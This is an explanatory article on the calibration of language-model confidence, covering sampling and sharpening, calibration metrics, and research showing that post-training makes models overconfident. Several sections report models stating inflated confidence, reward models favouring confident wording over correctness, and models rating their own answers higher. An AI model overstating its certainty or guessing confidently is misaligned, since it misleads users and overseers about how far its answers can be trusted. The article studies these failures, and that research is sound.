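# When miscalibrated uncertainty helps a language model and when it produces confident falsehoods

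## What it means for a language model's uncertainty to be calibrated

A language model is a program that, given the beginning of a passage, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities can be used to calculate the model's confidence in a whole answer, which can then be compared with how often such answers are correct. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. It is overconfident if its answers are correct less often than its confidence implies.

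Developers often get better results by making a model more confident in the answer it already favours, even when this makes it overconfident. Suppose every question in a test has two candidate answers, and the model always gives one a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. If the model is calibrated, the favoured answer is right on 60 questions out of 100. Picking answers at random in proportion to their probabilities gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Moving all the probability onto the favoured answer raises the score to 60%, but the model then has 100% confidence in everything it outputs. On the 40 questions where the favoured answer is wrong, it now gives that answer every time, whereas before it gave the right one 40% of the time.

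### From tokens to answers

A model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones already written. The probability of a whole output is the product of the token probabilities along the way:

$$p(y_1 y_2 \cdots y_n \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and y_1 to y_n are the tokens in order, so each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose a model is asked to name a writer. Its first token is "Mary" with probability 0.45 or "John" with probability 0.55. "Mary" is always followed by "Shelley", while "John" is followed by "Keats" or "Milton" with equal probability. The complete answers "Mary Shelley", "John Keats" and "John Milton" therefore have probabilities 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275.

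The software running the model still has to pick a token at each step. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Temperature, written τ, allows settings between these two. The software raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and below 1 they concentrate on the most likely tokens. At τ = 0.5, for example, a split of 0.6 and 0.4 becomes roughly 0.69 and 0.31. As τ approaches 0, the procedure becomes greedy decoding (*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, 2026). Sharpening is the general term for moving probability toward outputs that are already likely under the model, either during sampling or by further training.

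Temperature adjusts the probabilities of only the next token. Greedy decoding in the example begins with "John" and ends at an answer with probability 0.275, although "Mary Shelley" has 0.45. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature token by token is not equivalent to raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power. Squaring the whole-answer probabilities and rescaling gives "Mary Shelley" 57%, while a temperature of 0.5, which squares and rescales the probabilities at each token, gives it 40%.

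Strings are also not yet answers. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", or "It's Paris", or a full sentence, and each string has its own probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, add together the probabilities of all strings z that carry the same answer k:

$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z \text{ meaning } k} p(z \mid x)$$

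This sum is the model's answer confidence. There are too many possible strings to list, so the sum is estimated by sampling many responses at temperature 1, having another language model reduce each to a short answer, and counting how often each answer appears. If 14 out of 20 responses reduce to "Paris", the model's answer confidence for "Paris" is about 0.7.

### What training rewards

Pretraining fits a model to a large body of text, and its product is a base model. The quantity it minimizes is log loss, also called cross-entropy, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as

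$$L(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat p(x)]$$

where p is the distribution of the training text and p̂ is the model. In natural logarithms, giving probability 0.9 to what actually occurred costs 0.11, giving it 0.5 costs 0.69, and giving it 0.01 costs 4.61. Being nearly sure of the wrong thing is very expensive.

Log loss pushes a model toward calibration, which Nakkiran and colleagues explain with a small example. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but only 60% right. It could lower its loss by assigning less probability to its favoured answers. If each question has two candidate answers, reporting 0.6 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected loss from 0.696 to 0.673. They argue that pretraining should make such an easy improvement, but only if the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing one, because the correction begins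 at the first token.

Post-training follows pretraining and consists of instruction tuning on example requests and replies, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. These methods can reward a correct or well-liked answer without rewarding an accurate probability, so the argument from log loss is no longer a reason to expect calibration.

### Ten answers scored by hand

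*Calibration of Neural Networks*, a survey by Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), gives the formal condition for confidence calibration as P(right | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where p is the model's confidence in its top-ranked answer. A finite test can only approximate this condition.

| Answer | Confidence | Right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
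| 3 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. For example, if a model gives ten answers, the first five might have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, a gap of 0.1, and the other five confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.4, a gap of 0.2. The groups are the same size, so the ECE is the simple average of the two gaps, 0.15. The model is overconfident in both groups because its confidence is higher than its accuracy.

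Confidence scores rarely repeat exactly, so evaluators group them into ranges, or bins, and the choice of bins affects the result. If one bin is overconfident by 0.1 and another of equal size is underconfident by 0.1, the ECE is 0.1 when they are kept apart and zero when they are merged. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that papers rarely justify their bins. Their larger complaint is that developers publish no calibration results. They found none in the public reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

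The Brier score needs no bins because it is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The last column adds up to 2.25, so the score is 0.225, and lower is better. The Brier score is also strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster who reports anything other than their best estimate should expect a worse score, as Siegert (2013) explains in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*. Log loss is strictly proper too, but ECE is not.

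### The three parts of the Brier score

A Brier score mixes several things together, and a decomposition that Siegert credits to Murphy in 1973 separates them. Write P for the confidence, π(P) for the fraction of answers at that confidence that are right, and a for overall accuracy. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(P-\pi(P))^2]}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\text{Var}(\pi(P))}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

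The derivation combines two facts. Among answers that share a confidence, the mean squared error equals the squared gap between confidence and accuracy plus the variance of the outcomes within the group. The total variance of the outcomes, a(1 − a), equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' accuracies. Substituting the second fact into the first gives the formula.

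For the ten answers, the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.025. The two groups have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.4, each 0.2 away from the overall accuracy of 0.6, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225, as before. Siegert warns that the parts may not add up exactly when scores are binned, because confidence still varies inside each bin.

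The uncertainty term is irreducible in the sense that changing the stated confidence cannot change it. For a rain forecaster, it depends only on the weather. For a language model, the outcomes are whether its own answers are right or wrong, so answering more accurately changes this term too. A difference in Brier score between two models therefore may not reflect a difference in how well their confidence tracks whether their answers are right. Every strictly proper score, including log loss, has the same three-way split, according to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008).

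*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows that a forecaster can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, or the reverse. If it rains on every odd day and never on an even one, a forecaster who gives 100% on odd days and 0% on even days is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who gives 50% every day. Their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A third forecaster who gives 75% on wet days and 25% on dry ones is badly calibrated but scores 0.0625, which is better than the second. Most people would prefer the third forecaster to the second, because the third's forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

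The ten answers can go through the same exercise. Keep the answers and change only the confidence attached to them:

| Confidence for the two groups | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 60% | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 (corrected) | 60% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 and 0.8 (inflated) | 60% | 0.295 | 0.71 | 0.298 | 0.99 |
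| 0.6 throughout | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.67 |

AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same in the first three rows. (Log loss in this table applies to the judgment "this answer is right".)

Accuracy is the same in all four rows because the model's top-ranked answer to each question doesn't change. Raising the probabilities of all the candidate answers to a question to the same positive power, then rescaling them, doesn't change which is largest. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, made this kind of change by adjusting the temperature of an image classifier. On 40,000 test pictures, the adjustment cut the ECE from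 9.42% to 2.59%, while accuracy stayed at 85.14%.

The extra eight points in the toy case came from no longer sampling the 0.4 answer. Rescaling doesn't help a system that already outputs its most likely whole answer. Token-by-token temperature is an exception because it can reorder whole answers. At τ = 0.25, for example, "John Keats" and "John Milton" rise to about 0.35 each, while "Mary Shelley" falls to 0.31. Further training can also change the order.

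The model in the last row of the table always reports its average accuracy as its confidence. Its ECE is perfect, but its confidence is useless because it doesn't indicate which answers to double-check. Its Brier score and log loss are worse than those of the overconfident original. Chidambaram and Ge did the same with their image classifier, giving every prediction the average accuracy measured on a separate set of pictures. The ECE fell to 0.18%, far better than with any serious method they tried, while log loss more than doubled from 0.65 to 1.45. A low ECE with unchanged accuracy therefore proves little unless a proper score is reported too.

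### Four properties with one name

Researchers use the word "calibrated" for at least four properties of a language model.

| Property | What has to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration of answer confidence | The probability of the model's top answer, and how often that answer is right | On 100 questions where 70% of sampled responses agree, the majority answer is right 70 times |
| Calibration of stated confidence | The certainty expressed in words, and how often the answer is right | Of 100 answers marked "I'm 90% sure", 90 are right |
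| Generative calibration | The share of the model's output, and the share of training text, that falls on strings the model rates as likely | Strings above a chosen probability make up 30% of the training text and 30% of what the model writes |
| Entropy calibration | Average uncertainty while generating text, and average log loss on human text | Both come to 2.5 per token |

Only the first two involve truth. A model can pass the other two while writing falsehoods, because they compare text with text. Kalai and colleagues measure generative calibration as the difference between the two shares at a single probability threshold. They point out that a model with no knowledge of the language can bring that difference to zero by giving every string the same probability. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives an earlier definition, which applies to the pieces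 of information in a text instead of its strings. Kalai and Vempala chose this because calibrated token probabilities mean little by themselves. Old models that predicted each word from the previous two had them, and mostly produced gibberish.

Entropy calibration concerns longer pieces of writing. Entropy is the average of −log p̂ over the text a model generates, so it measures how unsure the model is as it writes. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) describes text with too much entropy as incoherent and text with too little as repetitive.

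A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.8 on half the questions and 0.6 on the other half, and is right 70% of the time on both. At a threshold of one half, the model's share and the true share are both 70%, so generative calibration holds at that threshold, but the confidence is off by 0.1 on every question. Base models can be well calibrated on short answers and still lose entropy calibration as their output gets longer. A model whose answer confidence is well calibrated can also write "I'm certain" with every answer.

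### Internal and stated confidence

That last mismatch matters most in ordinary use, because users see the words and almost never the probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also treat behaviour, such as hedging or refusing to answer, as a signal. They stress that one of these signals can be well calibrated while another is not.

A model's stated confidence tends to be too high or too low overall, but it still ranks answers somewhat usefully by how likely they are to be correct. In four models examined in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.16 and 0.27. Applying a non-decreasing correction fitted on separate questions reduced the ECE to between 0.005 and 0.032. In terms of the Brier decomposition, much of the problem was in the confidence values themselves, which are easy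 to correct. Evidence from inside the models suggests that internal and stated confidence are only loosely connected. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds well-calibrated information about accuracy along one direction in a model's internal activity and stated confidence along another, nearly at right angles to the first.

Whether a model's token probabilities or its stated confidence appear better calibrated can depend on the text placed before the answer when the probabilities are read. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested this with five open models and four question sets. It froze each model's answer, its stated confidence and the verdict on whether the answer was right, and varied only the preceding text. The token-probability score averages over the tokens of one particular string, so it is a cruder measure than confidence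 in the answer. Its mean was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so on average the ranking of the two signals reversed. By ECE, the better signal switched in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

Stated confidence also performed poorly in their results. When the researchers supplied an answer and asked only for a probability, the models rated a correct answer just 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong one from another model. On questions a model had got wrong, it rated its own wrong answer 0.044 higher than another model's wrong answer, although nothing in the prompt identified the author. A claim that a model "knows when it is wrong" should therefore specify the confidence signal and the prompt used.

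### Confident falsehoods and high-certainty errors

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement generated by a model. It can be "confident" because the model states it without doubt or because the model assigns it a high probability internally. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, and the model expressed no doubt about any of them, so each was a confident falsehood in the first sense. But three different dates in three attempts suggest that the model's probability was spread over many dates, so its answer confidence in any one of them was probably low.

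A high-certainty error is a false answer to which the model assigns high probability. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors with three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens, and how much the meaning varies across repeated samples. They found high-certainty errors with all three measures, even on questions the same model answers correctly when the wording is slightly different. Such an error is not a confident falsehood if the model hedges in words. For example, a model could assign 97% probability to Sydney as the capital of Australia and still write "I think it's Sydney, but I'm not sure".

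The model gives different dates when the birthday question is repeated, which shows that it is guessing. Repetition doesn't expose the Sydney answer, because the model gives it almost every time. Sharpening makes the two cases harder to tell apart. With the temperature near zero, the model would give the same wrong date on every attempt, although anyone able to inspect its probabilities at temperature 1 would still see that they were spread out. Training that concentrates the probabilities themselves can remove that sign of uncertainty too.

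## How calibration changes between pretraining and post-training

Base models' confidence in their answers is often well calibrated, but the same models usually lose this calibration in post-training. This happens because the log loss used in pretraining rewards accurate probabilities, while most post-training methods do not.

### Why log loss favours calibration

Take any group of possible outputs. Let q be the probability the model gives to the group, and t the fraction of cases in which the true text belongs to it. Now multiply the probability of everything in the group by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one again. The expected log loss changes by

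$$\Delta(s) = \log(sq + 1 - q) - t\log s$$

The first term is the loss that rescaling adds on every output, and the second is the gain when the true text is in the group. At s = 1, before any rescaling, the slope of this curve is q − t. If the model gives the group too much probability, setting s slightly below 1 lowers the loss. If it gives too little, setting s slightly above 1 does. When q = t, no adjustment lowers the loss. For example, if q is 0.4 and t is 0.3, setting s to about 0.64 brings the group's probability down to 0.3 and lowers the expected loss by about 0.02. A model that could still lower its loss this way has not finished training.

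Kalai and colleagues apply the argument to the set of strings whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The size of the slope then equals their measure of generative miscalibration, so they expect that measure to be small in any model flexible enough to approximate rescaling by a single number.

Nakkiran and colleagues apply it to answers. Their group contains every wording of the model's top answer, on questions where the model has the same confidence in that answer. Here q is the confidence and t is the accuracy, so the slope is zero at every confidence level exactly when the model is confidence-calibrated. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no rescaling of this kind, with s depending only on the confidence, would lower its log loss on those questions. Similarly, a model is close to calibrated if and only if such rescaling could lower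 its log loss only slightly.

The loss here is measured on new text, and it can rise while the loss on the training examples keeps falling. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why some image classifiers are severely overconfident. Developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often continue training after the loss on held-out images starts to rise, whereas developers of language models watch the held-out loss closely and stop before that happens.

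### From single tokens to whole answers

The theorem doesn't guarantee that pretraining will find the rescaling. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds any improvement the network can easily learn, so it matters whether the rescaling is easy to learn. The rescaling applies to whole answers, but the network can only change the probability of the next token.

Take the earlier example of a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions and right on 60% of them. One of the questions asks which river flows through Vienna. The model starts with "Danube" half the time. The other half it starts with "The", and 40% of those replies end up naming the Danube, so its confidence in that answer is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. To bring this down to 0.6, each next-token probability has to change according to

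$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times (s\,g + 1 - g)$$

where g is the chance that the reply will end in the top answer if that token comes next. With s again about 0.64, "Danube" falls from 0.50 to 0.43 as a first token and "The" rises to 0.57. After "The", the chance of naming the Danube falls from 40% to 30%. The total is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.3, or 0.6.

This correction makes the model worse on the Vienna question, where the Danube is the right answer, but it lowers the loss over the whole set. At the first token, it requires the overall confidence of 0.7, which determines s, and the value of g for each candidate token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the network could make the correction if it had access to these values. They only conjecture that ordinary pretraining learns to make it, and they support the conjecture with experiments.

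A base model is therefore expected to be calibrated only where it can predict the distribution of its own answers, which doesn't require identifying the correct one.

### Where base models are calibrated and where they are not

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of open-ended questions: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models (SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or, on the mathematics sets, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers estimated answer confidence from 50 responses per question and compared it with how often the most common answer was right. They tested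 over 650 combinations of model, question set and response style.

Nearly all the base models, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, although earlier research had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with size. A small model can be right much less often than a large one and still be well calibrated, because the log-loss argument only requires it to predict its own answers.

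On both mathematics sets, the same base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned step by step first. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it had only a weak lead over the others. For example, if 20 of 50 attempts reach the right number and the other 30 scatter over many wrong ones, the model's answer confidence is 0.4 even though its top answer is correct. Log loss can't easily correct this, because the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. Reasoning supplies information that wasn't available at the first token, which is also why it improves answers.

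The researchers also tested the supposed cause directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to give the final answer immediately, matching how often each answer appeared in the original model's 50 responses to each GSM8K question. Where the add-on matched those proportions closely, the original model was well calibrated. Both the match and the calibration were poor when the models reasoned step by step, and when the smallest model answered in sentences. This is only a correlation across 15 combinations of model and answer style, but the quality of the match predicted calibration without using the correct answers.

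The argument also depends on the test questions resembling the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the argument to fail on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. If a false belief is widespread in the training text, a model can match that text well and still assign high confidence to the falsehood.

### After post-training

The best-known early comparison comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but after post-training with reinforcement learning, the match was worse. Across the exams OpenAI tried, the post-trained model did about as well on average as the base model on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI withheld the details of its training method and data, so readers can't tell which step reduced calibration.

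Nakkiran and colleagues compared three open models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned with log loss on example requests and replies, and the same fine-tuned model after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of replies, one preferred to the other. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Many of the post-trained models in their wider set were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. With step-by-step reasoning, post-trained models were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones.

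More recent models show the same decline. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D. They ran each post-trained model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in chat format, which marks the question as the user's message and the answer as the assistant's.

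| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained (chat) | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained (plain) | ECE, post-trained (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
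| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With the plain prompt, post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points (0.131 on the scale in the table). The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. The Brier score, which measures both accuracy and calibration, also got worse for all six models, so the gain in accuracy didn't make up for the inflated confidence.

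The averages combine very different results. Llama 3.1 70B gained five points of accuracy with a fairly small rise in ECE. The smaller Gemma model ended with 58% accuracy and an ECE of 0.42, the same ECE it would have if it were certain of every answer. In each family, the smaller model finished with the higher ECE.

Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL, models that answer questions about images, before and after fine-tuning. It reports that calibration worsened on some question sets but improved on more. Both families were trained on example conversations, without reinforcement learning, so this fits the log-loss account. But log loss only pulls a model toward the text it trains on. According to the review by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that instruction tuning and synthetic training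 data were main causes of miscalibration. Fine-tuning on examples may therefore be safer for calibration than preference training, though not always safe.

### Rewards for the right answer

The simplest explanation for the overconfidence is that a reward for correctness has no resting point at the true probability. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, and the favoured one is right with probability t. If the model gives that answer with probability q, its expected reward is

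$$qt + (1-q)(1-t)$$

The slope of the reward with respect to q is 2t − 1, which doesn't depend on q. When t is above one half, the slope is positive, so training on this reward pushes q all the way to 1. Training on log loss would instead move q to t.

This inflates some confidences more than others. A question whose favoured answer has a 51% chance of being right and one whose favoured answer has a 99% chance both end at complete certainty, so the model's probabilities no longer separate them. Stopping training earlier does less damage to discrimination, because the slope is 0.02 for the nearly even question and 0.98 for the other, and the nearly even question therefore moves toward certainty much more slowly.

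Tests usually add a second incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining at any level of confidence above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who select models by such scores will favour the ones that guess, even if no individual training step penalizes doubt. Few developers measure calibration, so nothing in this process protects it, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue.

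Training on preferences can also concentrate probability, although it doesn't directly reward correctness. Xiao and colleagues (2025), as described by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, call this effect "preference collapse". In their account, optimizing for the preferred reply leads the model to neglect alternatives, including ones that may be correct. Both kinds of training sharpen the model's distribution, and whether that helps depends on how often the answer it concentrates on is right.

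### Reward models that favour confident wording

Reinforcement learning from human feedback often relies on a reward model, a separate network that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. Training then adjusts the language model to produce replies that score well. Leng and colleagues (2025; also reviewed by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues) found that reward models often give higher scores to replies that express high confidence, whether or not those replies are correct.

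Suppose two replies give the same wrong date, but one adds "I'm 95% sure" and the other adds "I'm 40% sure". A reward model biased toward stated confidence scores the first one higher. Over many examples, this teaches the language model to claim high confidence whether or not its answer is likely to be right. The bias could distort stated confidence even if the probabilities behind the answer stayed the same, so it needs a remedy separate from the correctness reward. Designers of calibration rewards try to provide one by scoring the stated confidence against whether the answer was correct.

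In the six-model comparison, post-training also worsened the calibration of the models' explicit judgments. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models about each of the four options in turn, using three methods: the probability the model gave to the word "true" when asked whether the option was right, a percentage, and a phrase from a scale from "very low" to "very high". The post-trained models had a higher ECE than their base versions under all three methods. But the base models weren't good at stating their confidence either. Qwen3 30B had an ECE of 0.04 when the researchers read the probabilities of its answers and 0.40 when they asked it for a percentage. The calibration that pretraining produces in a model's answer probabilities doesn't automatically carry over to a percentage the model states.

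### The chat format and the model's own answers

Post-trained models tend to open with conversational phrases such as "Certainly", and previous tests had almost always used the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore considered whether the format might cause the miscalibration, with the underlying model still calibrated. The plain-prompt results in the table largely rule this out. On average, the format accounts for only 2.7 of the 15.8 points between a base model and its post-trained chat version.

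The format does have a more specific effect, which they call ownership bias. They placed the same answer to a question in either the assistant's message, as though the model had written it, or the user's message, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. When the answer appeared as their own, the models' confidence in it was 15.8 points higher by the probability of "true", 18.1 points higher in percentages and 26.8 points higher on the verbal scale. ECE was also 9.8 to 26.1 points higher, depending on the method.

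Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer's presence in its own message as evidence that it had good reason to give it. The test's design supports a simple version of this explanation, because the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, including ones the model would hardly ever choose. An answer's position in the conversation was therefore enough to raise the model's confidence in it. One might have expected sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, to raise confidence in the user's answers instead. Kim and Kang found that models rate their own wrong answers above another model's, but that is a different comparison because their prompts didn't identify the author of each answer.

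The ratings were also inconsistent with each other. Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should sum to 100%. Their total averaged between 135% and 243% across the three methods when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they came from the assistant. Some of the clearest failures involved wrong answers. In one cluster, the models gave these answers close to zero confidence when they appeared in the user's message and as much as 60% when they appeared in the models' own messages.

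The bias also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options. On ordinary MMLU, GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, assigned between 7.6 and 22.2 points more confidence to answers presented as its own. Copying the model's answer into a user message before asking how confident it is partly remedies the problem. This requires no training and brought calibration close to the base models' in some cases, but it improves only the confidence estimate and leaves the original answer and its tone unchanged.

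### Is the loss of calibration necessary?

Rescaling an overconfident model's probabilities can reduce its ECE without changing which answer it ranks highest, so high accuracy doesn't require overconfidence in principle. Fitting the rescaling requires questions with known answers, and it can't improve the accuracy of the top answer. A stricter test is whether one set of weights can keep both the benefits of post-training and the base model's calibration.

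Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tried this by averaging. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and the base and post-trained versions have the same number of them in the same arrangement. In its simplest form, the mixture is

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{post}}$$

where θ stands for all the weights and λ runs from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the post-trained one). Their main results use a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, with very similar results. Neither requires any further training.

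The table gives their results at λ = 0.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Model | Base | Half-and-half mixture | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9%, 0.02 | 30.6%, 0.27 | 29.8%, 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4%, 0.02 | 44.1%, 0.27 | 39.8%, 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4%, 0.04 | 51.9%, 0.22 | 47.8%, 0.48 |
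| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7%, 0.06 | 29.0%, 0.11 | 28.1%, 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1%, 0.04 | 36.4%, 0.12 | 32.8%, 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6%, 0.06 | 45.5%, 0.15 | 43.1%, 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7%, 0.06 | 36.5%, 0.05 | 37.7%, 0.19 |

In six of the seven models, the mixture was more accurate than either of the two models it combined, and it undid between half and about four fifths of the rise in ECE. In the seventh, Llama, the mixture was 1.2 points less accurate than the post-trained model but undid the entire rise in ECE. λ was fixed at one half throughout, so these gains don't come from picking the best mixture for each model after seeing its score.

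On this test, much of the overconfidence was unnecessary for accuracy. Post-training had lowered accuracy in four of the seven models. Its main effect was on confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% while their accuracy changed little. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training moves the weights into a narrow region where predictions are very confident, and that averaging moves them back toward a broader one. They have no formal theory of why the averaged model should be more accurate than both of the models it combines. Moving the weights past the post-trained model in the same direction badly damages accuracy and calibration. At λ = 2, Gemma 3 12B scored 11.6% on MMLU-Pro with an ECE of 0.67.

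However, the mixtures lose much of what post-training is meant to add. At λ = 0.5, Gemma 3 12B's score on a test of following explicit instructions fell from 77.1% to 47.5%, and its score on the hardest competition mathematics problems fell from 55.8% to 43.0%. At λ = 0.9, the model kept nearly all of both abilities, but its ECE on MMLU-Pro was still 0.43. Calibration was therefore much easier to combine with factual accuracy than with being a useful assistant.

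Safety training was even more fragile. On ToxiGen, a test involving hateful language on which higher scores are safer, the post-trained Gemma 3 12B scored 86.4 and the base model 43.2. A mixture of 90% post-trained and 10% base weights scored only 58.2, and an even mixture scored 43.3. Hu and colleagues argue that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which is already public. Their results for Qwen2.5 7B don't fully support this, since all nine mixtures scored between 57.8 and 59.3, slightly below the base model's 60.3.

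## When concentrating probability on the likeliest answer raises accuracy

To sharpen a distribution, raise every probability to a power a above 1 and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

$$p_a(k)=\frac{p(k)^a}{\sum_j p(j)^a}$$

Here k can stand for an answer or a whole response. When k is a whole response, researchers call the result the power distribution. At a = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as a grows, nearly all the probability goes to the most likely option.

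Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three candidate answers to every question in a set. If it is calibrated on all three, the first answer is right on 60% of the questions, the second on 30% and the third on 10%. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, it will be right 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²).

| Power a | Probabilities | Accuracy when sampling | Overconfidence in the top answer | Log loss |
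|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 46% | none | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 53% | 18 points | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.94, 0.06, 0.001 | 58% | 34 points | 1.61 |
| Unlimited | 1, 0, 0 | 60% | 40 points | infinite |

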